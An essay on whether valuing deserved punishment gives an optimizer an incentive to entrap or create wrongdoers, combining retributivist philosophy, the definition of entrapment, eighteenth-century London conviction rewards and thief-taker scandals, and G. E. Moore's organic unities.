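# Entrapment and the incentive to manufacture punishable wrongdoing

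## How valuing punishment could reward causing wrongs

Many people believe that someone who does a serious wrong deserves to suffer for it, and that the world is in one respect better when that person suffers. But if deserved punishment is good in itself, an agent who wants as much good as possible might get more of it by tempting or provoking people into wrongdoing and then punishing them. Theologians faced a version of this problem when they asked why a just God would allow sin, and courts face another when a defendant committed a crime because an undercover officer suggested it.

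Suppose a rule gives an official one point for each guilty person the official justly punishes, and nothing for punishing an innocent person or imposing an excessive sentence. The official starts with people who have already done wrong. When none are left, the official can stop, or can try to earn more points by leaving an open cash box on the desk of an honest clerk who has debts. If the clerk takes the money, the theft is real, the clerk knew it was wrong, and a proportionate sentence earns the point. The official can then do the same thing again, because the rule doesn't penalize it.

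The official is an *optimizer*, an agent (human, institutional, divine or artificial) that picks whatever action scores highest on its objective. *Retributive desert* is the idea that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer in proportion to the wrong, whatever else the suffering achieves. An objective contains a *desert term* if part of it adds value when a guilty person receives deserved suffering. The official's objective consists only of a desert term, which hardly any philosopher would defend. Many do defend objectives that combine a desert term with other goods, and it is less obvious which actions would score highest on those.

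### Good to bring about, or right to do

Not every retributivist faces the problem, because one can hold that deserved punishment is right without holding that it is intrinsically good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014, revised November 2026) allows for this view. It gives as a principle of retributive justice that imposing deserved punishment is "morally right or intrinsically good", apart from any further benefit. An earlier version had only "intrinsically morally good".

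The legal philosopher Michael Moore is the best-known defender of the view that it is intrinsically good for the guilty to receive their just deserts. He also holds that their desert is sufficient reason to punish them. Berman (2011), in *Two Kinds of Retributivism*, calls such theories "consequentialist retributivism". They hold that the suffering of wrongdoers is valuable in itself and that the state has some reason to bring it about. Cahill, in *Retributive Justice in the Real World*, asks how police and prosecutors with limited budgets could put retributive theories into practice, and discusses this one under the heading "Maximize Desert". Cahill has existing offenders in mind, but the official with the cash box is following the same instruction literally.

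Other retributivists hold only that punishing is right. Rosebury, in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, contrasts justice as a noun, a good state of affairs that punishment brings about, with justice as a verb, a quality of the act of punishing. A duty to punish applies only if someone does wrong, so it gives nobody a reason to cause wrongdoing, just as the duty to keep promises gives nobody a reason to make more promises. A weaker position, "negative" retributivism, holds that guilt only limits whom the state may punish, and that the reason for punishing must come from aims such as deterrence. So the incentive arises directly only for people who think deserved suffering is a good worth promoting. It can arise indirectly on the duty view if an institution starts to count the punishments its officials carry out and rewards those who punish most.

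Part of this difference is the distinction philosophers draw between *agent-neutral* values and *agent-relative* rules. An agent-neutral value gives everyone the same aim, so if deserved suffering has that kind of value, anyone who can increase it has some reason to. An agent-relative rule gives each agent a special concern with what that agent does. A rule against leading others into wrongdoing is agent-relative if it forbids an officer to induce one theft even when doing so would stop two other officers from inducing one each. Some retributive theories are relational in a similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on these theories the state punishes because of its particular relation to the wrongdoer, not to produce an impersonal good that any well-placed agent could have produced. Such theories therefore don't aim to increase the total amount of deserved suffering.

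A related dispute is whether retributivism has to call suffering good. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the theory "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" that turns two evils, wickedness and suffering, into a good, and Victor Tadros calls it barbaric. Dahan Katz (2023), in *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution*, replies that these critics attack a view few retributivists hold. Some retributivists base punishment on duty and can accept that suffering is bad. Others say that wrongdoers deserve a certain response from other people, not suffering as such. Even those who call deserved suffering good, on Dahan Katz's reading, value a whole in which the wrong and the punishment are rightly related, rather than the suffering alone.

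These seem strong as replies to the charge of cruelty, but only the appeal to duty addresses the incentive. If the good thing is a fitting response to wrongdoing, more wrongdoing creates opportunities for more fitting responses, so an optimizer still gains from it.

### When making a wrong would pay

Dahan Katz considers the objection that retributivists ought to hope for more crime, and replies that a retributivist detests the original wrong as much as anyone, and that a world without the wrong is better than a world with the wrong and its punishment. Whether the world without the wrong is better depends on the sizes of four quantities, all positive. Let W be the badness of a wrong in itself, H the harm it does to victims, P the badness of the punishment (mostly what the punished person suffers), and C the good of the wrong being joined with its deserved punishment. Because C belongs to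 the combination and to neither part, a punished wrong is an *organic unity*, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. The idea comes from G. E. Moore, who applied it to pain added to wickedness.

Once somebody has done wrong, W and H are already on the books. Punishing then adds C − P, and is worth doing when C is greater than P. Making a wrong in order to punish it is a different proposition, because the optimizer also brings about the wrong and the harm. The change in value is

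C − (W + H + P)

and so the scheme pays only when C exceeds W + H + P.

Suppose a theft has W = 10 and H = 20, its punishment has P = 5, and C = 8. Punishing a theft that has already happened improves matters by 3, while arranging the theft and then punishing it makes matters worse by 27. An optimizer with these values would punish every thief it found and create none, which is the position Dahan Katz wants the retributivist to hold. But placing the value in the whole does not show that C is small enough to make arranging thefts a net loss, so that claim needs a separate defence.

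Whether manufacturing a wrong can produce a net gain depends on how much weight justice gets against happiness and suffering. Rosebury distinguishes three views. If justice outweighs any amount of suffering, H and P drop out of the sum and only W counts against the scheme. If justice merely breaks ties, a manufactured wrong can't produce a net gain, because the suffering in P already counts against it. Rosebury thinks almost all retributivists hold something in between, where the answer varies from case to case and some manufactured wrongs would produce a net gain. Tunick (2011), in *Entrapment and Retributive Theory*, points out that most police stings have no actual victim, because officers step in before anyone gets hurt, so H is about zero. With the numbers above, the scheme still loses by 7, but if the wrong were also petty, say W = 2, and C stayed at 8, it would gain 1.

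A retributivist will object that C should not stay at 8, because a petty wrong deserves only a petty punishment. Michael Moore speaks of the "small good" of punishing minor wrongs. C plausibly falls as W falls, but the idea of desert doesn't determine how fast.

The official with the cash box has a cruder problem. A score that contains only C and P leaves out the harm done by the wrong, so each arranged theft adds 8 − 5 = 3 points, even when it leaves the world 27 worse off. Someone can make this mistake without an extravagant view of justice, just by forgetting to count the harm of the crime alongside the value of punishing it.

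Carlon's *Entrapment, Punishment, and the Sadistic State* describes entrapment as the mark of a state that punishes as an end in itself, and no longer to give the guilty what they deserve. In the notation, such a state gives P a positive sign. That may be true of some police forces, but the incentive to entrap can exist even without valuing punishment for its own sake. An optimizer can count every year in prison as bad, value punishment only because the guilty deserve it, and still raise its score by making more people guilty.

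### From standing by to creating a wrongdoer

The least an optimizer can do to get a punishable wrong is to not prevent one. In *Entrapment, temptation and virtue testing*, Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022) adapt a real event. On 30 May 1842, John Francis shot at Queen Victoria in her carriage. Prince Albert had seen him draw a pistol the day before. In their version, Albert sees Francis loading the pistol on the 30th and keeps quiet until Francis raises his arm, so that the guards catch him in the act. Albert intends Francis to point the gun, but they think Albert does nothing impermissible.

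A little further along, the optimizer offers an ordinary opportunity. Tunick mentions an undercover officer who shows a wad of money while walking around a neighbourhood where pickpockets have struck many times. In another of Tunick's cases, police hid and watched an unlocked car with the key in the ignition, which is a less ordinary opportunity because people seldom come across one. An agent goes further and tempts the target when it wants the target to feel drawn to the wrong, as when an officer poses as a pensioner with an unsteady walk and drops some cash near a likely mugger. The next step is to press or provoke the target. In Tunick's example, an unmarked police car tailgates a driver who is keeping to the speed limit, the driver speeds up in alarm, and the officer writes a ticket. At the far end, the optimizer creates a person whose character and circumstances will lead to the wrong.

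An agent-neutral sum does not account for this scale. Letting a preventable theft happen and arranging one from scratch both add W, H, P and C to a sum that could have had none of them. Most people judge arranging one to be much worse. To match that judgment, an objective needs either agent-relative rules or a C that shrinks as the pressure on the target rises.

### What entrapment is

Entrapment means intentionally procuring a target's wrong in order to hold the target to account for it. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2017), in *The Concept of Entrapment*, spell this out in five conditions, with "agent" for the party who entraps and "target" for the party the agent means to catch:

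1. The agent plans for the target to commit some act.
2. The act is of a criminal, immoral, embarrassing or socially disapproved kind.
3. The agent procures the act by soliciting it, inciting it or persuading the target.
4. The agent intends that evidence should be able to link the act to the target, even if the only evidence is the target's own confession.
5. In procuring the act, the agent intends to gain the power to prosecute or expose the target, or to give a third party that power.

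Entrapment does not require a police officer or a crime. For example, a journalist can entrap a politician by luring them into something shameful but lawful. The agent also does not need to have a particular person in mind. An officer who offers drugs to strangers in a shopping mall until one accepts (another of Tunick's cases) meets the first condition.

Whether a case counts as entrapment depends mostly on the third condition, procurement. To procure an act is to influence the target's will through what one communicates. This can be done with a threat, a bribe, a request or a heavy hint, but not by slipping the target a drug that causes the act. Leaving a wallet on the pavement is not procurement, but leaving it there and saying "You could steal that!" is. The distinction can be very fine. In the 2017 paper, merely asking suspected dealers whether they have drugs falls short of inducing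 a sale, while in the 2022 paper "Do you have any drugs for sale?" appears as an example of procurement.

The last two conditions replace stricter ones in earlier definitions, which required the agent to arrest the target or to be in a position to observe the crime. Hill and colleagues object that the target might die during the crime, that a corrupt officer might want blackmail material rather than an arrest, and that an agent might miss the crime because of a car accident but still catch the target through fibres left on a screw. The agent must still aim to put someone in a position to prosecute or expose the target. A mafioso who manoeuvres a hanger-on into committing a kneecapping, just to bind him to the gang, has beguiled him but not entrapped him. An optimizer with a desert term will have the required aim almost automatically, since it gains from the punishment.

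The definition leaves open whether entrapment is wrong and whether the target is culpable. It therefore differs from the legal tests, which depend on the target's readiness to offend or on the conduct of the police.

The 2022 paper compares entrapment with two milder practices. In *virtue testing*, the agent deliberately gives the target a chance to do wrong, to find out or show whether the target is disposed to take it. Someone who leaves money out to prove that a colleague, Kim, is not a thief is testing Kim, and hopes Kim will not even feel an urge to take it. In *intentional temptation*, the agent wants the target to feel the urge to do wrong. The false pensioner never asks anyone to commit a mugging, and so tempts people without entrapping them.

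Hill and colleagues argue that asking matters because it allies the agent with the wrong. A target who says "but you told me to do it" has a real complaint, stronger than "but you tempted me". They conclude that entrapment is harder to justify, not that it is always impermissible. They consider all three practices worse when the agent believes that the target is not disposed to do such a thing in future, or when the agent does not intend the present act to prevent later ones. Both are true of the official with the cash box, because the clerk was honest and fewer thefts next year would mean fewer points.

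### Real guilt and fabricated guilt

An *induced wrong* is a wrong that the target would not have committed without the optimizer's action. Entrapment and induced wrongs overlap, but neither implies the other. Hill and colleagues imagine a seasoned criminal who is waiting to recruit the target but backs off after seeing the agent get there first. The agent still entraps the target, even though the target would have committed the crime anyway. The false pensioner, by contrast, may induce a mugging without entrapping anybody. An optimizer can also induce only part of a wrong. Tunick describes an undercover buyer who insists that a cocaine dealer cook the powder into crack before the sale, because crack carries ten times the punishment.

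*Fabricated guilt* is the false appearance of a wrong, created for example by planting drugs or using a perjured witness. The target has not committed the wrong, so the punishment produces P with no C to weigh against it, and any retributivist will condemn the punishment outright.

Induced wrongs are harder to dismiss, because the target actually commits them. *Entrapment Through the Lens of the Actio Libera in Causa* (2013) starts from the observation that an entrapped person would be liable if anyone other than the government had tempted them, and seems equally blameworthy in either case. Tunick illustrates this with the film *Double Indemnity*, in which Phyllis Dietrichson lures Walter Neff into killing her husband. Neff could not plead temptation as a defence, and it is not obvious why he would be less guilty if she had been an undercover agent.

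There are arguments that he would be. The philosopher Paul Hughes holds that temptation compromises both the target's autonomy and his guilt. Hill and colleagues answer that a temptation people can resist need not do this, and that autonomy can be compromised by degrees, so some guilt usually remains. Tunick considers a different argument, that a crime inside a sting typically risks no harm and that, on some retributive theories, a person who risks no harm deserves less punishment. If that is right, the lack of risk that reduces H to zero also reduces C, which removes much of the apparent gain.

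All of this assumes that the optimizer is scored on whether punishment is actually deserved. In practice, an institution rewards verdicts, and a conviction for an induced theft looks the same in its records as a conviction for a theft that never happened. Fabricating a theft may even be easier than inducing one, since nobody has to give in to temptation.

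## Rewards for convictions in London, 1692–1818

For more than a century the English state paid private people for guilty verdicts, and some of them manufactured crimes to collect the money. Parliament wanted to catch more robbers, not to increase the amount of deserved suffering. London had no detective police in the 1690s, so the victim of a crime usually had to find the culprit, pay the court costs and act as prosecutor. Many victims settled privately or did nothing, some because they did not want to be responsible for a hanging. *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) describes how the government used private interest to motivate these victims or to bypass them.

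In 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction. It extended the £40 to counterfeiters and coin clippers in 1695, to burglars and housebreakers in 1706, and in 1743 to convicts who returned early from transportation (banishment overseas). In 1741 it added a £10 reward for sheep and cattle thieves. From 1720 a series of royal proclamations added £100 for the conviction of anyone who robbed people on the streets within five miles of the centre of London. This offer lasted, with three gaps, until June 1752. While it was in force, the conviction of a single London street robber brought £140, when an artisan family lived on about £40 a year.

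### Who got the money

Payment followed a full conviction almost automatically, and nobody had to petition for it. Clayton and Shoemaker looked for the rewards due on 588 defendants whom the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, had fully convicted of highway robbery, burglary or housebreaking in three five-year periods between 1727 and 1784. They found 557 of them, or 94.7 per cent, and some of the others may have been in documents that are now lost. If a jury found a burglar guilty of only a lesser offence, by deciding, for example, that he had not forced his way in, he escaped a death sentence and the prosecution's side lost the whole reward.

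Judges divided each reward among everyone who had helped. The median number of recipients in London was seven, and a typical share was £8 of a £100 reward or £3 15s. of a £40 one. In 1730, for example, the court convicted Richard Smith of robbing Thomas Dickenson. A constable who had arrested two other suspects and recovered the stolen goods received £50 in all. An accomplice who had informed on Smith received £30 and escaped prosecution. Dickenson, whom the robbers had seriously wounded, received £12.

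Like the official's points, the scheme had no penalty when a robbery took place and no reward for preventing one. It was worse than the official's rule in one respect, because that rule gave points only for punishing guilty people, while the Treasury paid for a conviction whether or not the convict was guilty.

### Kelly and Ellis

*Thief-takers* caught thieves for a living. Before 1692, they mostly lived on fees from victims for getting stolen goods back. The best known is Jonathan Wild, who called himself "thief-taker general of Great Britain & Ireland" and was responsible for prosecuting as many as 150 thieves between 1714 and 1724. The blog post *Thief-taking and thief-making in Deptford* (carolineld, 2009) explains that Wild was good at locating stolen property because his own gang had stolen it. The rewards let him profit from the same thieves twice. He took fees for returning what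 they stole, using the threat of arrest to keep them obedient, and when they fell out of favour he could hand them over and claim the reward. The authorities hanged him in 1725.

In July 1754 Stephen McDaniel and three members of his gang, John Berry, James Egan and James Salmon, arranged for two youths, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to rob Salmon on the highway at Deptford, in Kent. The £100 proclamations had ended two years earlier, but the inhabitants of Deptford were offering their own rewards on top of the statutory £40, according to a 1756 news report reprinted by carolineld. The gang prosecuted the youths at the Kent assizes, the county's criminal court, and the judge sentenced both to death. The gang could then expect £40 for each conviction, plus the Deptford rewards.

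Joseph Cox, a high constable, had found out about the plot, and at the same assizes in August 1754 he exposed the four men and arrested them. Kelly and Ellis received a reprieve before the date set for their execution. In February 1756 an Old Bailey jury convicted all four conspirators, and the court sentenced each of them to stand twice in the pillory and to find security for three years' good behaviour. In an 1818 parliamentary speech on the affair, recorded in Hansard, the MP Henry Grey Bennet said that the crowd at the pillory killed one of the conspirators outright and that another died soon afterwards.

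Kelly and Ellis may not have committed a robbery. Bennet mentioned a man who "voluntarily submitted to be robbed", and said the judges thought that robbery required force. Salmon had helped to plan the theft from himself, so nobody forced him to give anything up. If there was no robbery, the gang could not be hanged as accessories to it. This may be why the four were tried for conspiracy, for which they were sentenced to the pillory.

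Salmon's consent also makes it hard to classify the youths' guilt as either induced or fabricated. If they believed he was an unwilling victim, they intended a real robbery, and someone who thinks desert depends on intention will say they deserved the same punishment as any other robber. Others, who think desert depends on the wrong actually done, will say that the gang fabricated the robbery and that the youths deserved at most the punishment for an attempt. Tunick's point about stings, that a crime which risks no harm may deserve less punishment, applies especially strongly here because Salmon's consent removed most of the harm and may have removed the offence as well.

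The gang's earlier accusation against Joshua Kidden, a porter, was clearly false. McDaniel, Berry and a woman named Mary Jones claimed that he had robbed Jones, and he was still protesting his innocence when the authorities hanged him in February 1754. In June 1756 a court convicted the three accusers of murder and sentenced them to death, but they were not executed. Tim Hitchcock and Robert Shoemaker's London Lives, a history of crime and poverty in the capital, suggests that lawyers may have doubted that "murder by perjury" was a valid offence, or that officials may have feared what the thief-takers would reveal about official collusion. The historian Ruth Paley thinks such fears explain why the authorities tolerated thief-takers for so long.

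### Vaughan's burglary

The statutory rewards continued after the scandal, and in 1816 a London police officer named George Vaughan tried a similar scheme with burglars. The online library Ex-Classics reprints an account of the trial. Vaughan's go-between, a former acting naval lieutenant named William Drake, proposed a burglary to a group of men, who agreed. Their first attempt, at a house in Gray's Inn Lane, failed because a watchman was nearby.

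Vaughan then paid for a second attempt, at the house of a Mrs M'Donald in Hoxton, and supplied skeleton keys and a crowbar. One associate, George Brown, kept Mrs M'Donald away. Drake led five targets, one of them thirteen years old, to the house, where Vaughan arrived with another associate, Robert Mackey, and arrested them. At £40 each, five full convictions would have brought in £200, and Vaughan had promised Drake a share. Instead Mackey confessed, Drake gave evidence, and Vaughan, Mackey and Brown were each sentenced to five years in prison. Two days later a jury found Vaughan guilty of helping to bring about another burglary, in December 1815.

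This case meets all five of Hill and colleagues' conditions for entrapment. Nobody had to lie about what the targets did, because the five men and boys had agreed to a burglary and gone to the house to commit it. If Vaughan's associates had kept quiet, a jury would have heard mostly true evidence and had good reason to convict.

### Fabricating, inducing and waiting

An unscrupulous thief-taker could earn a reward by framing an innocent person, by luring someone into a crime, or by leaving a young thief alone until he committed a crime that carried one.

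Fabricating a crime requires only witnesses who will swear to it, but the court may not believe them. Between 1730 and 1732, John Waller repeatedly prosecuted innocent men for highway robbery. He acted alone, and many jurors and judges distrusted him. Several of his cases ended in acquittals. Juries convicted only a few of the men, and all but one of those escaped hanging because the judges doubted Waller's evidence.

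Inducing a crime takes more money and effort than perjury. Vaughan had to buy tools, recruit a go-between and get a householder out of her home. He could then catch his targets in the act, which is much better evidence than false testimony. But more people know about the plan, and any of them can reveal it, as Mackey did.

In his 1818 speech, Bennet said that officers let young offenders go from one stage of crime to the next until they were "worth their weight", which meant £40. Pickpocketing and shoplifting carried no statutory reward, so Parliament paid an officer nothing for arresting a boy who picked pockets. If the court transported the boy, the officer also lost any reward he might have earned by catching him later as a burglar. An officer could profit without tempting anybody if he kept quiet until the offence was serious enough, as Prince Albert does in Hill and colleagues' version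 of the attack on Queen Victoria.

The evidence for this practice is mostly testimony. Bennet chaired a parliamentary committee on the police of London, and he relied on what magistrates and court officials had told it. The committee also collected figures on boys in custody, which Hansard records he had presented to the Commons in 1817. Of 200 boys held between August 1814 and October 1816, only 23 were there for a first offence, and one sixteen-year-old had been in custody 40 times. So the police knew young thieves long before they committed a crime that carried a £40 reward. But officers who arrested a boy 40 times were not leaving him alone, and the figures would look much the same if courts simply kept releasing children who stole small things.

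People could also exaggerate a real offence. Snatching a purse became highway robbery if the victim swore to violence or threats, and Clayton and Shoemaker think some prosecutors may have embellished their accounts this way. In the 1817 debate another MP, Butterworth, said he knew of police officers who had paid a lawyer to prosecute people over a street squabble to get an £80 reward. Even very small rewards could have this effect. The committee heard that officers regularly swore that people were vagrants, for 10 shillings each, and that some wondered whether this might be a better living than catching felons.

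### Evidence from 2,251 rewards

These stories are about particular people, and most come from trials or from a politician arguing for repeal. To find out how rewards affected the system as a whole, Clayton and Shoemaker assembled records of 2,251 rewards and 588 people who shared in them, and compared these with court records, including 75,742 Old Bailey theft trials between 1720 and 1828.

The £100 proclamations are the best test of the rewards' effect because they lapsed and returned several times. While one was in force, the Old Bailey tried an average of 5.0 defendants for highway robbery at each meeting of the court, compared with 2.97 when none was. The average fell from 3.97 to 2.4 when the offer lapsed in 1727, and rose to 4.98 after it returned the next year. However, the government issued proclamations when it believed robbery was increasing, so an increase in real robberies may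 explain some of the difference. In the second half of 1750, during a panic about crimes by returning soldiers, the average was 11.25 with no £100 reward on offer, slightly higher than just before the lapse. I think the repeated rises and falls are fairly good evidence that the money affected the number of defendants tried, but they don't show by how much.

The rewards may also have affected verdicts. These are the results for five kinds of theft at the Old Bailey between 1720 and 1790:

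| Offence | £40 reward | Guilty as charged | Guilty of a lesser offence | All guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway robbery | Yes | 42.9% | 12.1% | 55.0% |
| Burglary | Yes | 28.8% | 32.4% | 61.2% |
| Housebreaking | Yes | 22.6% | 44.5% | 67.1% |
| Pickpocketing | No | 9.8% | 40.6% | 50.4% |
| Shoplifting | No | 10.4% | 63.9% | 74.3% |

When a reward was at stake, juries convicted on the full charge more often, although they did not convict more often overall. Only a conviction on the full charge earned the reward, and Clayton and Shoemaker conclude that victims and witnesses pressed harder for one. In 1816, a Bow Street officer with over thirty years' experience at the Old Bailey similarly told a parliamentary committee that his colleagues could tip an evenly balanced case towards conviction because they stood to profit.

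This explanation fits the provinces less well. On the Western Circuit, the assize courts of six south-western counties, burglary and housebreaking carried the same £40 reward as in London, but between 1748 and 1752 juries there convicted on the full charge about as rarely as they did for pickpocketing and shoplifting. Only highway robbery had a markedly higher rate of conviction on the full charge, at 52.3 per cent. Jurors everywhere may simply have thought highway robbery a worse crime and more deserving of death.

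Parliament abolished the automatic statutory rewards in 1818. Highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking made up 10.5 per cent of Old Bailey trials in the ten years before abolition and 6.8 per cent in the ten years after. Their share fell because prosecutions for these offences rose only slightly, while prosecutions for all crimes rose much faster after the end of the Napoleonic Wars.

Whatever the exact size of the effect, the harm fell on the convicts and did not reduce anyone's share of the reward. A full conviction for any of the three offences meant an automatic death sentence, and the authorities carried out about half of London's death sentences between 1730 and 1790. From 1783 to 1787 they hanged 231 people in London for these three offences, more than two-thirds of everyone they hanged there.

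### How many crimes were induced

Clayton and Shoemaker warn that historians have paid too much attention to corrupt thief-takers. Surviving records for 1728–33 name 485 people who received part of a reward, and 91.5 per cent of them did so at only one meeting of the court. Of the recipients whose roles are known, four in five were victims or ordinary witnesses. Clayton and Shoemaker see little evidence of widespread corruption apart from the Wild and McDaniel scandals. The historian J. M. Beattie, who studied thief-takers in the City of London in the early 1730s, found only one possible case of corruption, which involved entrapment.

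Professionals mattered more by the middle of the century. Thief-takers and the Bow Street Runners, paid officers whom the magistrate Henry Fielding organised in 1749, shared in 5 of the 11 London rewards from 1749–51 whose recipient lists survive. The sample is small, and taking part in many prosecutions does not make someone corrupt. But Paley believes corruption among these men was endemic, and London Lives, which Shoemaker co-wrote, concludes that the rewards encouraged the crime they were meant to prevent.

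The records are not enough to settle this disagreement. A robbery arranged by a thief-taker left the same paperwork as any other robbery, with a charge, testimony, a verdict and a certificate dividing the reward. The certificate lists who received a share, but not who suggested the crime. Defendants sometimes claimed that witnesses had lied for the reward, but they were on trial for their lives and had reason to say so even if it was untrue. The McDaniel gang also seems to have avoided the Old Bailey, where the records are best.

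The number of robberies that took place is also unknown, so there is no normal level to compare with to detect a surplus of induced ones. When the £100 offer raised the number of trials, the additional defendants could have been robbers whom victims would otherwise have let go, petty thieves facing an exaggerated charge, or people like Kelly and Ellis, and a count of prosecutions does not distinguish among them.

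The exposed cases are a minimum, because each came to light through luck or unusual effort, such as Cox's vigilance or Mackey's confession. Bennet thought the true number was large. He told the Commons that McDaniel had admitted to giving evidence that convicted seventy people, that about twenty more had been victims of such plots in 1772, and that people had been doing this "day after day, and year after year". But he was speaking more than sixty years after McDaniel's arrest, in support of his own bill, and some of the seventy may have been ordinary robbers.

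### Bennet's remedy

By 1818 the rewards were also helping guilty people go free. Defence lawyers had learned to ask prosecution witnesses what they stood to gain from a conviction. In a housebreaking trial of the 1780s the barrister William Garrow asked a thief-taker, "What is the price of the blood of these men, if they are convicted?", and the jury acquitted. Bennet said that this "blood-money" weighed on witnesses and made people reluctant to testify.

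On 2 March 1818 he asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill. It would repeal the payments for convictions and let judges award prosecutors and witnesses their expenses in all felony cases, whether or not the jury convicted. He thought individuals should not have to pay for a prosecution that had reasonable grounds.

Under the old system, a prosecutor's expected profit was the chance of a full conviction multiplied by his share of the reward, minus his costs. With a share of £8 and costs of £3, he could expect to make £1 if the chance of conviction was 50 per cent, and £4.20 if false testimony raised it to 90 per cent. Under Bennet's plan he would get his £3 back in either case, so he would gain nothing by lying. He would also gain nothing by exaggerating a theft into a robbery, or by waiting for a pickpocket to become a burglar, because no crime would pay more than any other. He would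 lose money by staging a burglary, because no judge would knowingly reimburse expenses such as skeleton keys. The plan would also remove the expense of prosecuting, which was one of the main reasons honest victims had failed to prosecute.

Paying expenses would leave some bad incentives in place. If judges were generous with expenses, a person could still profit by bringing many prosecutions, including weak ones, and only the judge's discretion would prevent this. Officers could also seek convictions to win promotion, a problem that salaried police forces still have. An officer would no longer gain by letting a young thief carry on, but he would lose nothing by it unless his pay fell with each crime he could have prevented.

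Bennet also wanted to keep one reward for convictions, the "Tyburn ticket". Since 1699 anyone responsible for convicting a burglar, housebreaker or horse thief had been able to receive one, which excused the holder from serving as a parish officer. The holder could sell the ticket, so a burglar's conviction would still have been worth some money under Bennet's plan.

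## G. E. Moore on adding pain to wickedness

The thief-takers profited because nobody held them responsible for the robberies behind their rewards. An optimizer that counted the robberies as bad would gain by arranging one only if C, the good of joining a wrong with its deserved punishment, outweighed everything bad in the combination. G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher much earlier than the legal theorist Michael Moore, considered how large this good could be in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought punishing a wicked person can improve the world, but saw no reason to think that wickedness and punishment together are ever better than neither.

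Both claims depend on Moore's principle of organic unities, which he first illustrates with the awareness of something beautiful. Heathwood (2013) explains in *Organic Unities* that Moore gave little value to consciousness by itself and little to a beautiful object that nobody sees, but great value to a person's consciousness of the object. In an earlier chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore insists that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it.

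On Moore's view, pain is still bad when somebody deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) counts this in his favour. If deserved pain were simply good, the right response would be simple joy, but a decent person feels both satisfaction that justice is being done and sorrow at the pain. Thomas Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* contrasts Moore's reading with one that Christine Korsgaard has defended, on which parts can change value when they enter a whole. Both readings can give the same totals, so the choice between them doesn't change what an optimizer would gain. But someone who thinks of deserved pain as simply good may more easily forget the wickedness that made it deserved.

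### Less bad, but not good

Moore distinguishes two senses of the value of a whole. Its value *as a whole* is only what the combination adds, C. Its value *on the whole* also includes the values of the parts, so for wickedness and pain together it is C − W − P. W is the badness of a wicked state of mind, such as cruelty or envy, and P is the badness of the pain. Such a state of mind may never lead to an act, so H, the harm to victims, can be zero for now.

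Moore's main illustration is what he calls "vindictive punishment". He thinks wickedness and pain together may be a lesser evil than either alone. He reasons that C must be greater than P for the pair to be less bad than the wickedness alone, and greater than W for it to be less bad than the pain alone. But he also sees "no reason to think that such wholes ever are positively good on the whole", which limits C to at most W + P.

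Suppose W = 10 and P = 6. C must then be more than 10 and no more than 16, so let it be 12. The wickedness alone is worth −10, the pain alone −6, and the two together −4.

This gives Moore an answer to Hart's complaint about turning two evils into a good. In *The Morality of Punishment*, a review of A. C. Ewing's book of the same name, Broad (1930) had already called that complaint the main objection to retributive theories. Moore can agree that the total is never good, because his argument requires only that two evils together can be less bad than one alone.

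### Three calculations

What an optimizer should do depends on what already exists.

| What already exists | What the optimizer adds | Change in value | Result if H = 0 | Result if H = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickedness | Pain | C − P | +6 | +6 |
| Neither | Wickedness and pain | C − (W + P + H) | −4 | −9 |
| Pain | Wickedness | C − (W + H) | +2 | −3 |

The first row shows ordinary punishment, which H does not affect. Moore adds in *The Ideal* that the pain must not be too intense. If P rose to 15 and C stayed at 12, punishing would make things worse by 3.

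The second row is the cash-box official's scheme, which always fails if Moore's limit holds. The limit matters to Moore because he also holds that we have a duty to produce the greatest possible balance of good over evil. If creating a wrong and punishing it ever did more good than evil, and nothing better was available, he would have to call it a duty.

The philosopher W. D. Ross objected to this way of treating punishment. In *Ethics of Punishment*, he complains that it makes the good of punishing one effect among countless others. Just punishment then becomes one administrative act among many, and it needs the same justification as hurting an innocent person. Ross thought just punishment is distinctive because the guilty person has deserved it. His complaint applies to all three rows, since in each desert is only a quantity to add up.

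### Corrupting someone who already suffers

The third row is an inference from Moore's premise that wickedness and pain together can be less bad than *either* alone, which requires C to be greater than both W and P. Moore does not discuss this case, but his general statement seems to allow it. He writes that if one evil already exists, it may be worth creating another to go with it, and he does not require the wickedness to come first.

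An optimizer could teach a hospital patient who is in constant pain, and who wishes nobody ill, to enjoy the misfortunes of the people in the other beds. If she never acts on this and nobody finds out, H is zero. Her malice adds an evil of 10, but its combination with her pain adds a good of 12, so the world is better by 2. Most people would think the optimizer had made a bad situation worse. If her malice led her to do more than 2 units of harm, the harm would outweigh the gain, so the result mainly applies to people who are too weak or isolated to hurt anyone.

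Heathwood and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both explain Moore's example by comparing punished wickedness with unpunished wickedness, and neither considers adding wickedness to pain. Clancy makes a related argument in *Altruism and Desert* about encouraging people to make sacrifices for others. Such encouragement promotes virtue but leaves virtuous people worse off than they deserve, which Clancy argues counts against it. In the patient's case, her character gets worse but fits her suffering better. If a worse fit can count against improving someone's character, a better fit can presumably count in favour of corrupting it, though perhaps never enough to justify it.

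Moore could avoid the result by giving up the word "either". To justify punishment, he needs only C to be greater than P. If C were 8, punishing existing wickedness would still gain 2, while corrupting the patient would lose 2. But punishing can then improve matters only when the pain is less bad than the wickedness. Some retributivists will accept that, but not those who think the punishment should be as bad as the wickedness. For them W and P are equal, so C cannot exceed one without exceeding the other.

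Moore could also require that somebody inflict the pain *because of* the wickedness. The patient's illness is not a response to anything she has done, so her malice would not make it deserved punishment. Moore's text does not impose this condition, but his theory allows it. Hurka (2003) explains in *Moore in the Middle* that Moore treats the relation between the parts as belonging to the whole, so the right relation can be part of what is valuable.

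The condition gives less protection to people whose suffering the optimizer controls. A jailer holding an innocent prisoner could corrupt him and go on holding him, now as punishment. If the prisoner would have stayed in the cell anyway, the jailer has added no pain.

Some theories of desert reject the condition. Hurka (2014) points out in *Desert* that theories of moral desert usually compare the virtue or vice in a person's whole life with the happiness or suffering in it, whereas legal punishment is for a particular crime. On a whole-life theory, pain that came years before the vice can count as deserved, as the corruption argument requires.

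### Tragedy and the ideal world

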